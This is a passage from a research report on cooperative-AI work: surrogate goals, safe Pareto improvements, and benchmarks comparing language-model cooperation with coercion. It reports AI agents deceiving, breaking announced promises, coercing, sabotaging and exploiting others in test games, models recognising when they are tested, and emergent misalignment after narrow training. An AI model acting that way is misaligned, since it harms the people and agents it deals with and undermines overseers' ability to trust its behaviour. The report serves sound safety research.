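Surrogate goals also depend on a dual-use capability. The target of a threat has to change its own goals, or those of its representative, in a way that the threatener can verify. A threatener with the same ability could build an agent that verifiably wants to carry out threats. Research that makes an AI system's goals easier to prove would therefore help both sides. Research on how to use surrogate goals when agents can already make credible threats helps the threatener much less, so it is easier to justify under this priority.

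### CLR's work in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the Center on Long-Term Risk narrowed its research to two main subjects. According to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, its experiments concern undesirable personas in language models, and its conceptual work concerns safe Pareto improvements.

CLR researchers contributed to the original paper on emergent misalignment, in which models trained on narrow examples of bad behaviour often became malicious more generally. They also tested whether training models on zero-sum games makes them spiteful in other settings. CAIF helped fund that work, which CLR had not published when it wrote the review. This research concerns propensities, so it is less likely than training in negotiation to give AI systems new means of coercion. But knowing what makes a model spiteful could also help someone build a spiteful one.

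Safe Pareto improvements are changes to how agents play a game that are certain to leave no party worse off than it would be under the default way of playing. Surrogate goals are at least approximately an example. Another is an agreement to bargain as usual but, if bargaining fails, to accept the result of a simulated war. The parties don't have to agree on what is fair, and each makes the same demands as before. DiGiovanni presents this work as a way to promote "differential progress on cooperative commitments", so CLR now describes its own research in the language of this priority.

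An agent that expects any conflict to be harmless may demand more, much as insured people may take more risks. For example, it might demand 60% of a disputed resource when it would have demanded only 50% if it had known that the other side would not take part in the arrangement that makes conflict harmless. If the other side then refuses to take part, a real conflict becomes more likely. A possible solution is to adopt surrogate goals before making any other bargaining commitments, so that whoever sets the demands still has something to lose from threats.

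### Leaving the problem to later AI systems

AI systems capable enough to cause a catastrophe may also be capable enough to discover safe Pareto improvements themselves, which would make research on these techniques less useful now. DiGiovanni agrees that such systems will probably use the techniques by default, but he doesn't think this is overwhelmingly likely, because early AI systems or their developers might rule them out by mistake.

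In a commitment race, for example, two AI systems might each bind a successor to demanding 60% of a resource before seeing the other's commitment. By the time they discover that the demands are incompatible, greater intelligence may not help. Each could have promised to back down if the demands conflicted, but might not have done so because the other could exploit that promise.

A sensible safety rule could have a similar effect. If developers forbade an AI system to change its values without human approval, and a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests allowing an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot reach any humans. Developers would have to make sure that a misaligned system could not use this exception to change its values in other ways.

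The lock-in argument supports a fairly small set of projects. It is a good reason to study commitments that AI systems or developers might make soon and could not reverse, but not to improve cooperative skills in general, since later systems could acquire those skills themselves. The 2022 posts similarly recommended giving low priority to questions that researchers could leave to aligned AI assistants. CLR's plans largely follow this advice. CLR intends to test whether current models endorse commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, propose inexpensive precautions to AI companies, and prepare to hand less urgent theoretical questions to AI systems.

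### Publishing or withholding results

CLR is developing a benchmark to show which parts of this research AI systems can do reliably. By default, it plans to keep the benchmark internal, because AI companies could use it as a training target, improving their models' general conceptual reasoning, which is dual-use. The natural plan for its tests of current models is to share the results with company safety teams. These tests cover narrow mistakes rather than broad bargaining behaviour, partly because trying to correct broad behaviour could have large and harmful side effects.

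Publishing has benefits too. After the paper on emergent misalignment appeared, researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere ran follow-up studies. CLR researchers also led work on a simple technique that can prevent the problem, and Anthropic found it effective in its own experiments. Companies would have been slower to adopt a result that CLR had kept to itself.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. DiGiovanni reports that an algorithm in a 2024 paper he co-wrote needs reworking because it offers the other side a fallback outcome unconditionally, leaving them little to lose by bargaining harder. He credits Lukas Finnveden with pointing this out. The algorithm was meant to reduce conflict, but in a real negotiation it could have encouraged more aggressive demands.

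CAIF's advice to consult safety-minded colleagues before risky work is a compromise between publishing and secrecy. A few outside readers can look for errors and harmful uses while the researchers can still withhold the result.

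## Testing whether progress has favoured cooperation

A test of differential progress must show that an intervention, such as a new training method or a new set of rules for agents, increased welfare-improving behaviour more than the ability to coerce. The result must hold across many partners and settings and not simply reflect a gain in general skill. Clifton and Martin called for such measurements in their 2022 seminar.

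In an invented example, a new training method raises a model's cooperation score from 40 to 60 out of 100 and its coercion score from 20 to 35. As with CAIF's definition, whether this favours cooperation depends on the measure. The cooperation score rose by more points (20 against 15), but the coercion score rose by a larger factor (1.75 against 1.5).

Neither comparison accounts for what the scores mean for the people affected. Suppose the coercion score is the percentage of targets who give in to the model's threats. In Clifton's threat game, a threatener that always follows through loses 0.6 on average if 20% of targets give in, but gains 0.45 if 35% do. The training would have made extortion profitable, which probably matters more than the points or the proportions.

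Whether the new method favours cooperation also depends on what ordinary training would have done. If a second copy of the model receives the same amount of ordinary training and scores 45 for cooperation and 34 for coercion, the new method accounts for 15 points of cooperation and only 1 of coercion. It then favours cooperation on either measure. If the second copy instead scores 58 and 22, the method accounts for 2 points of cooperation and 13 of coercion. Without the second copy, researchers could not tell these two cases apart.

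### Cooperation scores and general skill

Ordinary training can raise a safety score because many safety tests reward knowledge and reasoning. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens. They combined each model's results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, weighting the tests to spread the models' scores as widely as possible. They then correlated the models' ranking on each safety test with their ranking on capability. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on the safety test.

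Scores on about half of the safety tests correlated strongly with general capability. For ETHICS, which tests whether models recognise everyday moral considerations, the correlation was 82.2%. For MACHIAVELLI, which measures harmful and power-seeking behaviour in text adventure games, it was −49.9%, so more capable models tended to behave worse. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge may correlate more with capability than tests of propensity do, but they warn against relying on this distinction instead of measuring the correlation each time. A low correlation shows only that a test measures something other than general capability, not that the test is good.

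In an early experiment on cooperation between language models, *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) had five copies of the same model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. The remaining fish double each month, up to that limit, so the agents can together take 50 tons a month indefinitely. They choose their catches privately and then discuss the results. GPT-4o did best of the 15 models tested, but it sustained the resource for the full 12 months in only 53.3% of runs across this and two similar scenarios. Many smaller models exhausted the resource in the first month.

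These results correlated closely with the models' reasoning skills. Scores on a separate test of choosing a sustainable catch accounted for 92% of the variation in how long the resource lasted. A developer could therefore have raised the cooperation score considerably just by building a model better at this sort of problem.

Piatti and colleagues also tried prompting agents with universalisation, the moral habit of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. They reminded each agent that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than the sustainable limit. This made the resource last four months longer on average. But the reminder also told the agents what the limit was, so part of the gain may have come from their not having to calculate it.

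A replication by Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, supports this suspicion. Large models could sustain the fish stock with or without the reminder, while smaller models failed without it. However, they ran each setup only three times. If the pattern holds, the reminder mostly helped weaker models do what stronger models could already do, which is a poor reason to fund it under this priority.

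However, more capable models do not always cooperate more. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, with instructions to maximise their own points. When the models played each game only once, newer ones such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 defected almost every time, while the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the four games. Even a selfish agent benefits from restraint at the lake, because it can go on fishing, but it does not benefit from cooperating in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. A model that gets better at pursuing its own interests can therefore score higher on one cooperation test and lower on another.

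### Different partners and different games

CLR's early experiments suggested that an agent may cooperate less well with partners from separate training runs. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) found that separately trained agents still cooperated in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma but had difficulty in games with more than one reasonable way to cooperate.

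One of these was a lopsided version of Bach or Stravinsky. If both players choose Bach, one gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2, and if they choose differently, both get nothing. An agent that maximises the total prefers Bach, which yields 5 rather than 4, but an agent that dislikes inequality prefers Stravinsky. Both agents are cooperative by a defensible standard, but they can still end up with nothing. When agents were trained separately, success fell slightly if they shared a standard of fairness and sharply if they did not. A test that used only the Prisoner's Dilemma would have missed this failure.

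Agents that could switch between standards did better, but they also became easier to exploit, because a partner who refused to switch could impose its preferred standard. A test that only counted agreements would score these flexible agents highly without measuring how easily they can be exploited, or the incentive this gives other developers to build agents that refuse to switch.

Language models vary just as much from game to game. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five agents announce their moves before making them, over ten rounds of six different games. The share of announcements that each model broke depended heavily on the game:

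| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% | 96.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 61.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% | 98.6% |

Even a high rate of broken promises does not show whether anyone was harmed. In one game, diners split a bill equally, so each is tempted to order something expensive. GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick agents both broke their word more than 96% of the time. But the Llama agents announced expensive meals and then ordered cheap ones, earning 2.99 each on average, while the GPT agents ordered expensive meals and earned 2.

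When Shi and colleagues mixed the models, some treated announcements as binding and others as empty talk. The resulting payoff gaps appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. A test therefore needs to record each agent's payoff as well as the group's average, because the average could rise even while one agent exploited the others.

### The case against relying on the Prisoner's Dilemma

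In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* (2025), Cecilia Elena Tilli argues that further experiments with language models in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma are unlikely to show how advanced agents will behave. Tilli objects that the games are simple, and that the models are sensitive to framing, have weak strategic skills and can detect when they are being tested. Some of these objections apply more strongly than others to the models of 2026.

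It is easy to classify a move as cooperative in a simple game, but generalising from simple games to complex situations remains hard. The models that Tewolde and colleagues tested did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma, perhaps because the game is simple or because it appears often in training data.

Language models can also change their behaviour when a researcher rewords a game without changing the payoffs. Shi and colleagues provide only indirect evidence of this, since they changed the games themselves, but their study shows that no single game could reveal how honest a model is in general.

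The objection that a model may cooperate only because it fails to see how it could gain by defecting, and may stop once it becomes more competent, is now much weaker. In the experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, most newer models defected when they stood to gain from it and cooperated much more often when the rules made cooperation worthwhile. They usually justified their choices by self-interest. They still made mistakes, however. For example, GPT-5.2 regularly missed the better outcome in Stag Hunt, a game in which both players do best by cooperating if each expects the other to cooperate.

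Test awareness remains a problem, and it is unclear which way it biases the results. A model that recognises a test might behave better because of its safety training, or it might show less restraint because it concludes that nobody will really get hurt. More realistic scenarios may help, but they do not show what the model believed.

### Testing one property at a time

Tilli's alternative is to study the separate properties of agents that affect how their interactions turn out. The list came out of a workshop at a 2025 retreat and has five clusters:

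| Cluster | Examples of properties |
|---|---|
| Basic motives | Altruism, spite, impartiality between partners |
| Modelling itself and others | Predicting other agents, judging whom to trust |
| Communication and commitments | Credibility, trustworthiness, persuasiveness, coerciveness, deception |
| Norms | Recognising and following norms, punishing those who break them |
| Strategy | Looking for Pareto improvements, choosing allies, resisting exploitation |

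The Cooperative AI Foundation lists coerciveness and deception alongside trustworthiness because all three help predict what happens between agents. It does not label any property as good or bad, since that depends on the agent's other properties and where it is deployed. This is useful for studying differential progress because researchers can measure trustworthiness and coerciveness separately and see whether an intervention changes them by different amounts.

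The approach needs studies of how a property changes the outcome of interactions, such as the universalisation experiment, and studies that measure how far an agent has the property. Tilli's example of the second kind is a set of questions by Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems, in which another party may have predicted the agent's choice. Tilli also cites this work to show how researchers can track whether a propensity changes as models become more capable.

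Researchers can test a single property with many tasks, which makes it easier to separate from reasoning ability and the effects of wording. Some of these tasks may also be harder for a model to recognise as tests. But if the list of properties leaves out an important one or defines one badly, the results may not predict much. Tilli therefore still sees a role for simulated games, which researchers can use to check whether agents with known properties behave as expected.

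### Measuring harmful skills

The Cooperative AI Foundation's earlier measurement grants mostly concerned cooperation, although one to Natasha Jaques and Sergey Levine also covered deception. In 2025 the foundation funded a project on coercion. It reports granting 639,830 Swedish kronor for 2025–2026 to Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University. The project aims to develop practical measures of the dual-use capabilities that enable coercion and to model the risks at different capability levels.

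Hatz is also a co-author of the most detailed study of the subject so far, which does not list the grant among its acknowledgements. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, instructed AI agents to influence other agents by persuasion, deception or coercion. In one setting, two agents negotiated a meeting time for their users. An agent with no instruction to use undue influence got its preferred time in 2.7% of runs. The other results were:

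| Instruction | Agent got its preferred time | No meeting agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 13.4% |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 44.7% |

The last column matters because a failed negotiation was worse for both sides. Coercion often helped the agent that used it, but it also often prevented a deal. The coercion runs allowed fewer turns, so the 44.7% may be somewhat too high. In other settings, where one agent reviewed another's requests, deception again had the largest effect, and coercion had the smallest and least consistent one.

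Low coercion scores did not always mean low ability. In the review settings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to coerce in 95% of the runs that called for it. This is reassuring about the model's propensity, but it is little evidence of what the model could do if someone removed its reluctance. The skills were also hard to isolate, since more than half of the persuasion runs in those settings contained false claims despite instructions forbidding them. And the study has no separate score for cooperation, so it can't be used to test whether a model's helpful and harmful skills rise together.

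*Fig* (Gu, Wang and Ouporov, 2026) presents a system that automatically builds games that give a model an opportunity to behave in a particular way. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, each played 204 scenarios three times. The models tried to cooperate in 79.6% of episodes in the cooperation scenarios. In the scenarios designed to elicit each of the other behaviours, they attempted deception in 54.8% of episodes, betrayal in 49.7%, sabotage in 43.1% and exploitation in 30.3%.

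These figures do not show that the models were more cooperative than deceptive, because each behaviour had its own scenarios and some may have offered stronger temptations than others. The rates also combine all five models and measure what the models tried to do, not how well they could do it. The method would be more useful for judging differential progress if researchers tested one model on the same scenarios before and after an intervention.

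### How close the evidence comes

None of these studies demonstrates differential progress. The work of Tewolde and colleagues comes closest, because they greatly increased cooperation without changing the models at all. On their scale, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The average across the four games depended on the rules:

| Rules | Average payoff |
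|---|---|
| Single game, no additions | 0.07 |
| Changing partners, with access to their records | 0.23–0.32 |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 0.59 |
| A mediator that can act for the players | 0.70 |
| Contracts that set payments between players | 0.80 |

Only the rules changed, so the models' coercive skills cannot have improved. This fits the view that cooperative arrangements are easier to separate from coercive arrangements than cooperative skills are from coercive skills. The gains also persisted under simulated competition. As more successful models became more common in the population, average payoffs under repetition, mediation and contracts rose to almost 1.

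But new rules can also create opportunities for coercion, which the benchmark did not measure. The benefits of contracts were also uneven. A version of Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned an average of 1.14, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 0.56. In these games, a player can earn more than 1 only if others earn less than they would from full cooperation, so some of Gemini's gains left other models worse off.

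A fuller test of contracts would include outsiders who have not signed them. Researchers could let agents propose contracts that reward harming these outsiders, and compare the losses from such contracts with the gains from ordinary agreements. They would also need to vary the agents' partners and include some that try to exploit the system.

To test a training method, researchers would need to compare the resulting model with a copy that received ordinary training. They would need to measure both how often each model coerces others when free to choose its own methods and how well it does so when instructed to. If they measured only how often, a method that made a model more reluctant to use threats but also better at them could pass as differential progress.
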